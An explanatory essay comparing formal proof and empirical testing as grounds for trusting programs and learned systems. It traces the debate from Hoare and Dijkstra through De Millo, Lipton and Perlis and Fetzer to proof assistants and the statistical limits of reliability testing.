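# Formal proof and empirical testing as grounds for trusting learned systems

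## What do a proof and a test each tell us about a program?

Testing and formal verification are the two main ways of finding out whether a program does what it should. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking or finding the proof, that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Alan Turing sketched a method for proving programs correct in 1949, as Bowen recounts in *Formal Methods*, and Robert Floyd independently developed similar ideas in 1967. Two years later, Tony Hoare turned them into a system of logical rules in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*.

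Developers still rely on testing, use and repair for most software, and rarely prove programs correct unless safety or security is at stake. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s over which approach makes software reliable. The argument now extends to neural networks, whose behaviour is learned from data.

### A specification for the larger of two numbers

A program that returns the larger of two numbers is small enough that a reader can follow both a test and a proof of it in full. *Functions and Definitions*, a chapter of the textbook *Functional Programming in Lean*, includes one called `maximum`. It takes two natural numbers, `n` and `k`, and its whole body is `if n < k then k else n`.

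Before anyone can test or prove this, someone has to write down what "larger" requires. Call the result m. Two conditions are enough, and *Setup & Installation*, a teaching exercise for the verification language Dafny, uses the same pair:

- m ≥ n and m ≥ k
- m = n or m = k

Together, the two conditions allow exactly one answer. Suppose m and m′ both meet them. Then m′ is one of the two inputs, and m is at least as large as either input, so m ≥ m′. By the same argument, m′ ≥ m, so m = m′. A program that meets both conditions on every input has functional correctness, meaning that it always does what its specification requires.

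Either condition alone allows wrong programs. A program that returns n + k + 1 satisfies the upper one, and a program that always returns n satisfies the lower one. Teaching materials also contain mistakes about such conditions. The Dafny exercise presents x + y + 1 as an incorrect maximum that meets the upper condition for all integers, including negative ones, but for −5 and 0 it gives −4, which is less than 0. Course notes from the University of Maryland present a "fully specified" routine for returning the smaller and then the larger of two numbers. The specification requires that the first result be no greater than the second and that each result equal one of the inputs. A routine that returns its first input twice meets this specification, but it turns 5 and 3 into 5 and 5.

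Professional standards bodies have also had trouble defining a maximum. The 2008 IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to store fractional numbers, had to cover "not a number" (NaN) values, which stand for invalid results such as zero divided by zero and can be quiet or signalling. Under the 2008 rules, the maximum of a number and a quiet NaN is the number, but the maximum of a number and a signalling NaN is a quiet NaN. The answer can therefore depend on the order of comparison, as Chen (2017) showed in *The Removal/Demotion of MinNum and MaxNum Operations from IEEE 754™-2018*. For example, an ARM instruction that compares a list in pairs can return 2 as the maximum of 1, 2, 3 and a signalling NaN. Comparing 3 with the signalling NaN gives a quiet NaN, and comparing that with 2, the maximum of the other pair, gives 2. A proof that the instruction followed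 the 2008 rules would have been correct even though the instruction returned 2. The revised standard, which IEEE published in July 2019, recommends new operations instead.

Bowen follows the usual terminology, in which validation means checking whether the specification is the right one and verification means checking whether the program meets it.

### Testing the program

The textbook evaluates maximum on 13 and 14 and gets 14. Two more tests also pass. The inputs 14 and 13 give 14, and the inputs 7 and 7 give 7.

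A tester now knows that the actual program, on the actual machine, gave the right answer for three pairs. This knowledge requires very few assumptions. The tester had to know the right answers, but didn't have to assume that the compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions), the operating system and the chip worked correctly, because the tests used all three and could have revealed a fault in any of them.

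The tests alone establish nothing about a fourth pair. Hoare described how programmers who find that a program seems to work on a reasonably wide variety of cases believe that it always will. They are often right. But suppose a programmer writes maximum differently, computing n − k and returning k if the difference is negative and n otherwise. This version passes the same three tests. It can fail if negative numbers are allowed and the machine stores integers in 32 bits, wrapping around when a result doesn't fit. For n = 2,000,000,000 and k = −2,000,000,000, the difference should be 4,000,000,000, but it wraps around to −294,967,296, so the program returns k, the smaller number.

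Testing every pair would show whether the program is correct, and sometimes that is possible. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes this point about any function with a finite set of inputs. Two 8-bit numbers make 65,536 pairs, which a computer can test in an instant. Two 32-bit numbers make 2⁶⁴ pairs, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

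Edsger Dijkstra did a calculation of this kind for the multiplier in a machine at his university. It accepted two 27-bit integers, and testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) points out that the multiplier would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but because nobody could know in advance which ones, every one had to be right. His famous remark about testing appears there as a corollary. The NATO report of a software engineering conference in Rome in October 1969 records a shorter version he gave there: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

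The report prints the remark directly after one by Alan Perlis, who held that a number of test cases, properly studied, would exhaust the testing problem. The two positions are closer than they sound, because both rely on looking inside the program. Dijkstra was writing about a mechanism treated as a black box, which one can run but not inspect, and his remedy was to inspect it. Choosing Perlis's cases well also requires inspecting the program. Reading maximum shows that it can only return k or return n, but testing each branch once does not establish that it is correct. The subtraction version also has two branches, and one test of each misses its fault. Extending a result from one pair of inputs to all pairs requires an argument about the program's text, which is a proof when written out in full.

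Such arguments had already been useful on real software. At the same meeting, Peter Lucas described a proof about a PL/I compiler that had exposed an error in its storage allocation. According to the NATO report, neither the compiler's writers nor the product tests had found the error.

### Proving the program

For any two natural numbers, either n < k or it isn't.

- If n < k, the program returns k, so m = k. Then m ≥ k, because they are equal, and m ≥ n, because n < k. The result is one of the inputs.
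- If n is not less than k, then n ≥ k, and the program returns n, so m = n. Then m ≥ n and m ≥ k, and again the result is one of the inputs.

That covers infinitely many pairs in a few lines. Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R for such results. It means that if condition P holds before program Q runs, R holds when Q finishes. Here P is empty, because the program accepts any two natural numbers, and R consists of the two conditions on m.

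The condition "when Q finishes" means the proof doesn't show that Q will finish. Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. He proved that when it stops, the quotient and remainder are correct. If y is zero, the program never stops, but the theorem is still true because it covers only runs that end. Hoare acknowledged this limit. Maximum has no loop, so it can't run forever.

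The proof also used the fact that if n is not less than k, then n ≥ k. This is true of natural numbers but false when one of the inputs is a floating-point "not a number" value, because both comparisons are then false. The subtraction version relies on a similar fact, that n − k is negative exactly when n < k. This holds in ordinary mathematics, so that version has an equally short and correct proof, yet the program still returns the wrong number on the 32-bit machine. Three small tests and a proof about ideal integers all miss the fault. A test with very large numbers would catch it, as would an attempt at a proof from the rules of the machine's own arithmetic.

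Dijkstra answered the complaint that real machines never offer perfect arithmetic by stating at the outset which properties the proof relies on, then requiring the machine to have them. Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, expressed the practical worry more lightly in a 1977 memo that he quotes in *Frequently Asked Questions*. He told colleagues to beware of bugs in his code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it."

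### What the proof leaves to trust

People make mistakes in proofs, and proofs about large programs are long and dull, which makes the mistakes hard to see. A proof assistant is software in which people write proofs and the computer checks them mechanically. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are the best known. To prove maximum correct in Lean, a user enters the program, states the two conditions as a theorem, and gives instructions that amount to "split on whether n < k, then finish each case by arithmetic". These instructions, called tactics, build a complete proof in a spare logical language. A small component, the proof kernel, then checks every step. (An operating-system kernel is a different thing: the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privileges and on which everything else depends.)

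Because of this division, only the proof kernel has to be right. Rocq users can load tactics written by strangers without fearing bugs in them, since the proof kernel checks whatever the tactics produce. Lean's proof kernel is small enough, according to *What is the kernel?*, that outside developers can write their own version and recheck proofs independently. The proof kernel must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. A faulty tactic usually wastes an afternoon of its user's time, but an unsound proof kernel could certify the n + k + 1 program as a correct maximum.

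Even a sound proof kernel leaves things uncovered. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof's conclusion to hold of the running system but that the proof does not cover. *Trust*, a page from a guide to Lean, reproduces an itemised list by Mario Carneiro. Applied to maximum, with one addition at the end, it comes to roughly this:

- Lean's logic is sound, and so is the program that checks proofs in it.
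- The compilers that turn the Lean text into C, and the C into machine instructions, preserve its meaning.
- The hardware and operating system behaved properly, both while checking the proof and while running the program.
- The two conditions on m are what everybody wanted.

Checking by Lean cannot remove the last item. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean can check only the first. Further proofs can shrink the other items. In 1969, Hoare hoped for proofs of the compiler and the circuits as well, which would leave only the reliability of the electronics. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the most thorough proofs in existence, tell people who worry about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, because those are much more likely to cause trouble.

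The three tests checked everything from the source code to the hardware, but only for three pairs of numbers. The proof covered every pair, provided that the machine running the program matches the description used in the proof.

### Programs that nobody wrote by hand

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. One common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

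Two such units can compute the maximum of n and k. The first receives n − k and outputs it when n is larger, and zero otherwise. The second passes k through unchanged. Adding their outputs gives n when n is larger and k otherwise. Changing a few weights makes the same code return the smaller number instead.

In practice, an algorithm sets the weights. Developers start with random weights and feed in examples with known answers, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data in this way. Suppose the fitting gets every weight exactly right except one, so that the output of the n − k unit is multiplied by 0.99 instead of 1. On 14 and 13 the network gives 13.99, which rounds to 14, and it passes the other two tests as well. On 1,000 and 0 it gives 990. After rounding,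 its answers are right as long as n exceeds k by less than 50, so if all the examples used numbers below 50, none of them would have exposed the fault.

A proof about the code would not have exposed it either. The code is a few lines that multiply, add and replace negative sums with zero, and a careful programmer could verify them. The proof would show that the program computes the weighted sums correctly, which is true for the good network, the faulty one and the one that returns the smaller number. The three differ only in their weights. Maximum has two weights in its output layer, so a reader can spot the odd one, but large networks have billions of weights, and a single weight seldom means anything on its own.

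A network that computes the maximum can be checked against a specification, but people mostly use learning for tasks that have none. For example, a network might have to report whether a photograph contains a pedestrian. Its input is a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel, and nobody knows how to write down conditions on those numbers that hold exactly when a person is in the picture. If someone did, a programmer might not need the network. Developers instead have a collection of photographs that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The labels give the right answer only for those photographs, much as the three tests gave it only for three pairs.

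The grounds for trusting maximum depended on things that such a network lacks in whole or in part. The proof needed a written specification and a text that a reader could divide into cases. Choosing good tests took some understanding of how the program worked, and judging the results took known right answers. Researchers can prove some properties of networks, and developers test networks on an enormous scale. It remains unclear which grounds for trusting ordinary programs also apply to systems whose behaviour nobody wrote down, and how much trust they justify there.

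## Why did critics say that proofs could not make software trustworthy?

Some early advocates of formal verification expected it to replace testing. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, compared debugging to checking a theorem by substituting numbers, and called programmers' reliance on it "a mathematical disgrace". The phrase comes from *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), his notes for a talk he had last given in 1962.

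The best-known attack on this ambition appeared in May 1979 in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that verification was bound to fail because even a correct formal proof would give nobody a good reason to trust a program. (Alan Perlis had defended well-chosen test cases at the 1969 conference in Rome.) They began by asking why anyone believes a theorem.

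### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

Working mathematicians almost never write formal proofs. Bertrand Russell showed in *Principia Mathematica* that one can reduce ordinary proofs to strictly formal steps, but three volumes took him barely past elementary arithmetic. Mathematicians' usual proofs are messages to other mathematicians. An author first tries a proof out on a colleague at a blackboard. If the colleague finds it believable, a draft circulates, referees examine it and a journal prints it. Readers then restate the result, generalise it, look for other proofs and use it in their work. A community comes to believe a result through this social process of reading, reuse, criticism and repair. The process catches errors that the author missed, though sometimes slowly. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven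 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

De Millo and colleagues took such cases to show that a proof by itself does little to establish a theorem. The cases also show that mathematicians can miss errors when they check each other's proofs. In one example, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and couldn't find a mistake in either. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only when a third proof supported the American result. At least one of the first two proofs had to contain a faulty step, and a mechanical check of both, written out formally, would have found it. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), the letters that the journal printed in November, W. D. Maurer of George Washington University wrote that mathematicians accept wrong theorems because they don't use computers to check their proofs.

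Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI International, made a different use of the comparison with mathematics. The May issue also contained the ACM's policy on publishing algorithms. It specified acceptable dialects of Fortran, indentation and comments, but didn't ask for any argument that the algorithm worked. Lamport compared an unverified program to a conjecture, and proposed that programmers should have to convince readers by the same frail, human standards that mathematicians apply to each other. The journal printed this as a reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport described it as a plea to change the policy. He thought that their paper made excellent observations but offered a false choice, between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts for it. (There were, he admitted, quite a few of the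 enthusiasts.)

An informal correctness argument of the kind Lamport wanted can go through the social process like any other proof. Long formal arguments are harder to defend.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues wrote that verifying even a tiny program could fill dozens of pages with nothing but substitutions and simple algebra. Nobody would sketch such a proof on a napkin or run into a friend's office to share it. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and, hours later, gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer can't really read the proof, so he has to accept it on faith or not at all. They thought nobody could force himself to read such a proof, even when the stakes were as high as in air-traffic control.

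Maurer denied that verifiers have nothing to tell each other. A colleague of his couldn't see why a certain eleven-line sorting program always stops. The program walks along a list of 100 numbers, comparing neighbours. If two neighbours are in order, it moves one place forward. If they aren't, it swaps them and moves one place back, except at the start of the list, where it moves forward instead. It stops on reaching the end. Since its position I goes up and down, it isn't obvious that it ever gets there. Maurer had driven about a mile down the nearest interstate when the answer came to him, and he rushed back to share it. Let U be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order. Then 2U − I + 99 falls at every step:

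- If the neighbours are in order, U stays the same and I rises by 1, so the total falls by 1.
- If the program swaps them and steps back, U and I both fall by 1, so the total falls by 1.
- If it swaps them at the start and steps forward, U falls by 1 and I rises by 1, so the total falls by 3.

The total is a whole number that can't go below zero while the program is running, so the program must stop.

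De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer's anecdote was about a compact, interesting algorithm, and asked whether he would think as hard about the report-writing code in an accounting package. They had already granted that people read proofs of algorithms, so the anecdote doesn't weaken their argument about ordinary software.

Maurer had a better reply, that nobody has to read the proof, just as nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces. Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan took up the comparison in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009). They recalled that when Grace Hopper wrote the first compiler in 1952, nobody would use it. People came to trust compilers by using and repairing them, which is also a social process. In a proof assistant, the small proof kernel most needs this kind of scrutiny, because it then checks the 20,000 lines. Peter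 Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, wrote on a mailing list in *Fetzer* (2019) that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that formal proofs are impenetrable, but that this isn't much to worry about.

Critics also objected that formal proofs would be too long. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that a formal proof of one conjecture by the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan would take 2,000 pages, even with set theory and elementary analysis taken for granted. They also cited a result that a computer able to decide the truth of every formula of up to a thousand bits in a simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of a proton. Maurer answered that someone can prove a particular formula without being able to decide all of them. Proofs can also use earlier theorems, which keeps a formal proof to perhaps ten or a hundred times the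 length of the informal one. In one case, a short paragraph of algebra became 63 formal steps. Maurer estimated that a computer executing a million instructions a second could check the 1,907 pages of *Principia* in under two hours.

He was right about this. By 2009, Asperti and colleagues could cite machine-checked proofs of several famous theorems, including the map-colouring theorem that Kempe had got wrong. Each proof was 30,000 to 75,000 lines long. They also described a case in which the social process broke down and machine checking was needed. Thomas Hales had used a large amount of computation to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. After three years, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* believed the proof but couldn't check it thoroughly, so Hales started a project to check it formally.

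Forty years after the paper, Richard Lipton (2019) admitted in *A Polemical Overreach* that he had mixed feelings about it, but he stood by its main point, that a proof must explain why something is true. He contrasted Hales's formal proof with Maryna Viazovska's solution of the packing problem in eight dimensions, which several mathematicians understood within days and which led to a solution in 24 dimensions within a week. Lipton's point describes well what mathematicians want from proofs, but it is a weaker objection to program verification, because people who depend on a program mostly need the theorem about it to be true. Engineers who later modify the program do benefit from knowing why it works.

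### From a requirement to a specification

De Millo and colleagues also thought that verifiers had matched up mathematics and programming wrongly. They proposed a different match, and Asperti and colleagues pointed out that it was almost exactly the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that William Howard had circulated in 1969:

| Mathematics | The analogy they attributed to verifiers | Their own analogy | Curry–Howard |
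|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Program | Specification | Type |
| Proof | Verification | Program | Program |
| Formal check of the proof | – | Verification | Type checking |

A type normally specifies what sort of value a program produces, such as a natural number. Richer types can include conditions on the value. In Lean, for example, a programmer can give `maximum` a type that requires a number m and a proof that m meets the two conditions from the previous section. Checking the type then amounts to verifying the program, so the analogy critics used against verification describes how some of today's proof assistants work.

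Somebody has to write the specification. A requirement starts out as an informal idea of what people want, and a program is formal, so there must be a step from informal to formal somewhere between them. De Millo and colleagues observed that this step must itself be informal, so no proof can cover it. They didn't consider this a reason to reject verification, since they had nothing against informal reasoning, but they wondered how people who hoped for certainty would accommodate it.

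Maurer conceded the point completely. He distinguished program correctness, which one can prove, from specification correctness, which one can't, because "we have no way of proving what users want". In his experience, specification errors were usually more common than program errors. Nobody in the later debate seems to have disagreed. Lipton asked in a 2019 essay who proves that the specification is correct. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expects AI to automate proof writing and thinks the main difficulty will then be the specification.

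Even people who accept this disagree about how much a proof is worth. Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, wrote in his letter that he couldn't recall a single case in which a correctness proof would have been useful. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, whose staff spent 48% of their hours on maintenance and enhancement. Only 17% of that time, or about 8% of all hours, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Much more went on changes that users had asked for. But the survey covered office software, and it measured labour rather than how serious each bug was. A bug in a missile system might matter more than all the others even if it took only an hour to fix.

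Joshua Turner, another correspondent, argued that a specification precise enough for a machine is itself a program and contains the usual mistakes. A verifier could then show only that two versions of the same requirements agree. How serious this is depends on how much simpler the specification is than the program. The conditions for maximum don't include a method for finding m, and sorting can be specified in a sentence (the output is in order and contains the same items as the input) however intricate the method. At the other extreme is De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's example of the French national railway, whose payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Both the specification and the program would have to list the rates, so a proof would mostly compare one list with a copy of it.

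Critics also worried that a program and its specification are not independent. When a program fails, developers in practice change the program to fit the specification, or the specification to fit the program. After enough of these changes, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. For example, a programmer who can't prove that a result is at least as large as both inputs might drop that condition, and could then verify a "maximum" that always returns its first input. Maurer replied that the mathematical part is still necessary, which is true but doesn't remove the problem.

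Some useful programs have no specification to start from. SYNCHEM, a program for working out how to make organic chemicals, was a success whenever it synthesised one, and De Millo and colleagues couldn't see how anybody would formalise that standard. The network that detects pedestrians in photographs has much the same problem. Their argument about Reverse Cuthill–McKee, a method for reordering large tables of equations, was less convincing. Programmers knew from experience that it beat an older method years before anyone could prove it, and De Millo and colleagues said that the lack of a proof had made every program that used it unverifiable. But the missing proof was that the method was better, which nobody would have needed in order to prove that the equations still had the right solution after reordering.

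### Programs that change

De Millo and colleagues argued that verification would not scale up from small algorithms, which researchers could already verify, to large systems. The claim that it would was the only defence of verification they found appealing. It relied on large systems consisting of small algorithms, so that proofs of the parts would eventually add up to a proof of the whole. But large systems also contain patches and improvised fixes, and De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that more than half of the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages. The specification of a working system may also change daily, while that of an algorithm can stay the same for centuries. Programs are discontinuous too, in the sense that altering a single bit can wreck one. De Millo and colleagues therefore saw no reason to expect a proof to carry over even to a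 program that differed by one line.

Maurer called this one of the paper's most important fallacies. A programmer who carefully changes a correct program can keep most of the old proof, although a careless change can make the program incorrect, and then no proof exists. For example, a program can find the largest of three numbers by computing maximum(maximum(a, b), c). By the two conditions, the inner result, m, is at least as large as a and b, and is one of them. Likewise, the final result is at least as large as m and c, and is one of them. It is therefore at least as large as all three numbers, and is one of the three. This argument relies only on the two conditions, so a programmer who completely rewrites the code inside maximum has to reprove only those conditions.

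In the same way, Maurer wrote, a main program with n subroutines needs only n + 1 proofs. He admitted exceptions, such as subroutines that can alter their caller's variables directly, for which the proof techniques of the time were doubtful. Asperti and colleagues made a similar point about checking mathematical proofs, where a checker can rely on a lemma without unfolding its proof.

This answers the claim that proofs can't be combined, but it doesn't help much when the specification changes, because every proof that relied on the old conditions must be rechecked. How serious that is depends on what proofs cost, and in 1979 they were very expensive. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, and acknowledged that this wasn't worth the money.

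### The Titanic effect

De Millo and colleagues expected that verification, even if it worked, would make matters worse. Engineers build redundancy into a system because they don't fully understand it, and they tend to remove it as they become convinced that the system is right. If the system then fails, the failure is massive and uncontrolled. They called this the Titanic effect, and suggested that a system fails more severely the more firmly its designer believes that it can't. Their evidence was the programming language Euclid, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify all Euclid programs.

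Maurer objected that no sensible verifier would print only "VERIFIED". It would also give the conditions under which the program works and what it does under them, and a programmer can add a check that those conditions hold before going ahead. He expected verified programs to misbehave like workers who follow every rule literally, such as by posting a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified otherwise.

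That is a fair account of what a proof contains, but the Titanic effect is a claim about how designers behave when they have one. Verification doesn't require designers to remove safeguards, though the Euclid example shows that some were prepared to. The example doesn't show that any system failed more badly as a result. It couldn't have at the time, because nobody had yet verified a working system, as the critics themselves complained.

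### What the critics predicted

The paper contains several claims that later events could contradict:

- Nobody will be able to verify a system large and flexible enough to do a real-world task.
- No automatic verifier will ever return "VERIFIED" for a real program.
- Proofs of small parts will not add up to a proof of a large system.
- Verifiers will not read or build on each other's work, so no community will form.
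- Programs designed for verification will be especially prone to massive, uncontrolled failure.
- Verification will not play the key role in computing that proofs play in mathematics.

The first prediction was wrong. By the end of 2025, Kleppmann could list several large systems that people had verified, including a C compiler, a set of cryptographic protocols and an operating-system kernel. The seL4 kernel alone would be enough to refute the prediction. The last prediction has held up much better. According to Kleppmann, formal verification is still used mostly in research projects, and is uncommon even among engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft. Cook (2018) recounts in *Software quality* that Hoare himself came to ask why so many pessimistic predictions about unverified software had failed.

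Kleppmann says verification is rare because proofs take so much labour to write. If that is the reason, machines that write proofs could make them common. De Millo and colleagues gave a different explanation, that a proof convinces only the people who have read it. On that view, machine-written proofs would convince nobody, because nobody would read them.

De Millo and colleagues responded to the letters with a challenge that was fair in 1979. They saw no objective evidence that verification was even as effective as ad hoc testing, and had only the testimonials of verifiers to go on.

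### Fetzer and the physical machine

Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument from the social one, which would apply even if everybody read every proof. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which he regarded as causal models of those structures. People can prove things about an algorithm, but a running program is a physical process, which they can know about only through observation, and observation never gives certainty. He concluded that verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, "is not even a theoretical possibility".

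The proof of the subtraction version of maximum missed a fault because it assumed ideal integers. A proof based on the machine's actual arithmetic would have exposed the fault, but Fetzer's argument implies that no such improvement is ever enough, because a chip can overheat or a connection can break whatever rules the proof assumed.

Hoare was a main target, although in 1969 he had not hoped that proof could cover the electronics. The logician Jon Barwise, who reviewed the dispute for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), quoted Hoare's statement that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be found from its text by deduction. A reader, Richard Dudley of MIT, pointed out that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied in February 1990 that restoring the words doesn't settle the matter. He argued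 that Fetzer is right and a proof is impossible if "environment" means a physical computer, whereas a proof is possible if it means a mathematical description of the computer, but is only as useful as the description is accurate.

Most replies to Fetzer say that a gap between a mathematical model and a physical machine is normal in science. William Bevier and two colleagues, in a letter that Barwise discusses, noted that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like the corresponding mathematical function. But they wrote that denying any useful relation between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible. They wanted verification to give highly accurate predictions, not mathematical certainty. Lawrence Paulson, who works on proof assistants, makes the same case from the history of physics in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Newton proved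 theorems about a mathematical model of the world that is wrong about electrons and black holes but was accurate enough to land people on the Moon. Paulson thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who wants to give up testing altogether. He reports that even the developers of seL4 still test its timing and the parts that their proof assumes are correct.

Paulson doesn't regard testing as a full answer either. After a short drive, a driver can predict fairly well how a car will handle a steep hill, but briefly testing software doesn't allow such predictions. He compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. De Millo and colleagues had used this jaggedness of programs as an argument against proofs, but it is at least as much of a problem for generalising from tests.

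In an earlier message in the *Fetzer* thread (2019), Ladkin tried to refute Fetzer by arguing that verification is possible. Verification compares a program with a specification, and some specifications allow any behaviour. Every program meets such a specification, even while running on a real machine, and the proof takes one step. The argument is valid, and it shows that Fetzer should have said which specifications he meant. But a specification that allows any behaviour gives a user no reason to trust the program. If a specification rules out some behaviour, such as returning the smaller number, a proof that the running machine meets it has to assume something about the hardware.

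Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, faced this question in verifying Viper, a microprocessor that engineers at the British defence ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had designed for safety-critical uses. According to Cohn, they intended from the start that someone would formally verify it. They specified it at a series of levels, each less abstract than the one above. Cohn's *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* described a machine-generated proof that the top two levels were equivalent. That was a substantial result, but verifying the chip also required proofs linking the lower levels, down towards the circuits.

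Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, examined which aspects of hardware and software people can verify, in contrast to what they sometimes claim. Paulson prefers this to Fetzer's treatment because it focuses on claims that exaggerated what the proofs covered. Cohn's question is also easier to act on, since a buyer can ask which levels a proof connects and who checked the other levels. Each proof relates one description to another, so however many proofs engineers add, they can find out whether the lowest description matches the silicon only by examining and testing chips.

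Fetzer was right that a proof about a running program is conditional, since it shows that the program will meet its specification if the machine behaves as the model says. But he was wrong to treat this as fatal, because there can be very good evidence that the machine does behave that way. Barwise thought that models of computers were more reliable than most models in applied mathematics, since people build computers and know quite well how they work. One description of a processor also serves every program that runs on it, and all of those programs help to test the description.

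Barwise was much less happy with models of everything around the computer. He wrote that many bugs in widely used software come from situations or uses that nobody anticipated, rather than from programming errors. To rule them out, a proof would need a model of the program's surroundings and its users, including what users believe about the program and whether they can use a mouse quickly and accurately. He thought modelling the computer or the solar system was easy by comparison. Advocates most wanted proofs for applications such as air-traffic control, where Barwise considered unexpected situations an ever-present danger.

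## How much reliability can testing demonstrate?

Most software in use by the mid-1990s worked, although hardly any of it had been proved correct. Tony Hoare, whose 1969 rules had raised hopes for proof, thought this needed explaining. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he recalled that professional programmers delivered between one and ten errors per thousand lines, so it had once been reasonable to predict that unreliability would severely limit the size of software. Instead, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines and received thousands of updates a year. By the count he cited, dependence on computers had led to several thousand deaths, but software errors accounted for only about ten, mostly through wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

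### Why unproved software mostly worked

Hoare's explanation was that programmers had adopted the habits of other engineers. Designers had to defend their reasoning to colleagues before a project could move to its next stage. Programmers also wrote defensive code that ignored implausible messages, stopped waiting for replies that took too long, and ran "software audits" that reset suspicious entries in the system's tables to safe values. These audits had raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare noted that a telephone exchange can lose a little data this way without anybody noticing, but said he could hardly recommend the method for air-traffic control.

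Hoare thought tests were most valuable when people treated a failure as evidence against their methods. In a well-run factory, engineers who find a defective part re-examine the whole production line until they find the cause. Many programmers just corrected the error and carried on. It puzzled Hoare that this worked so well, since whatever had caused the error could go on causing others.

He guessed that software errors come in two populations, one that bites immediately and a larger one that hardly ever bites. People use even general-purpose programs in highly stereotyped ways, so early users soon run into the first kind and programmers remove them. After that, a typical new error may be so improbable that it wouldn't recur for 5,000 years. If a hundred such errors turn up every year, about half a million must remain, and correcting each one as it appeared would take a thousand years to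 cut the error rate by a fifth. (Researchers who test compilers with random programs deliberately look for errors that ordinary use seldom reveals.)

A program can be full of errors and still be very reliable if those errors rarely cause failures. As Dijkstra remarked, testing can't show the absence of bugs, but users of such a program may have little reason to care about the bugs that remain.

In 1995, Hoare wrote that "the world just does not suffer significantly from the kind of problems" that he and his colleagues had set out to solve. Moshe Vardi, who quotes this in *Program Verification: Vision and Reality*, reads it as a partial retraction of the 1969 vision. Hoare gave up the forecast that unproved software would be dangerously unreliable, but he still credited formal research with ideas that programmers used every day, such as automatic type checking. He also wanted researchers to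 concentrate their proofs on areas such as synchronisation and recovery from partial failure, where an error can go unnoticed for years and then cost millions. His explanation holds only as long as people keep using a program as they always have.

### The rule of three

To estimate how often a system fails, a tester can run it many times and count the failures. Suppose the trials are independent and the system fails each one with the same unknown probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small, and is therefore about 5% when pn is 3. So after n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

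Three hundred clean trials, for example, put the failure rate at 1% or less. The three tests of `maximum` would have shown only that it fails less than 63% of the time, even if someone had drawn the inputs at random. (For so few trials, one has to use the exact formula.)

The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one unit, or 340 years for a thousand units. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

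The limit of one failure in a billion hours is strict because a fleet flies for many hours and each aircraft has many critical systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that if one such system just met the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. These figures imply that the fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, only a thirtieth of the hours needed. The aircraft would therefore retire before their own service record could show that the system had met the limit.

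### Why the shortcuts fail

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could get around these numbers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the requirement above. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

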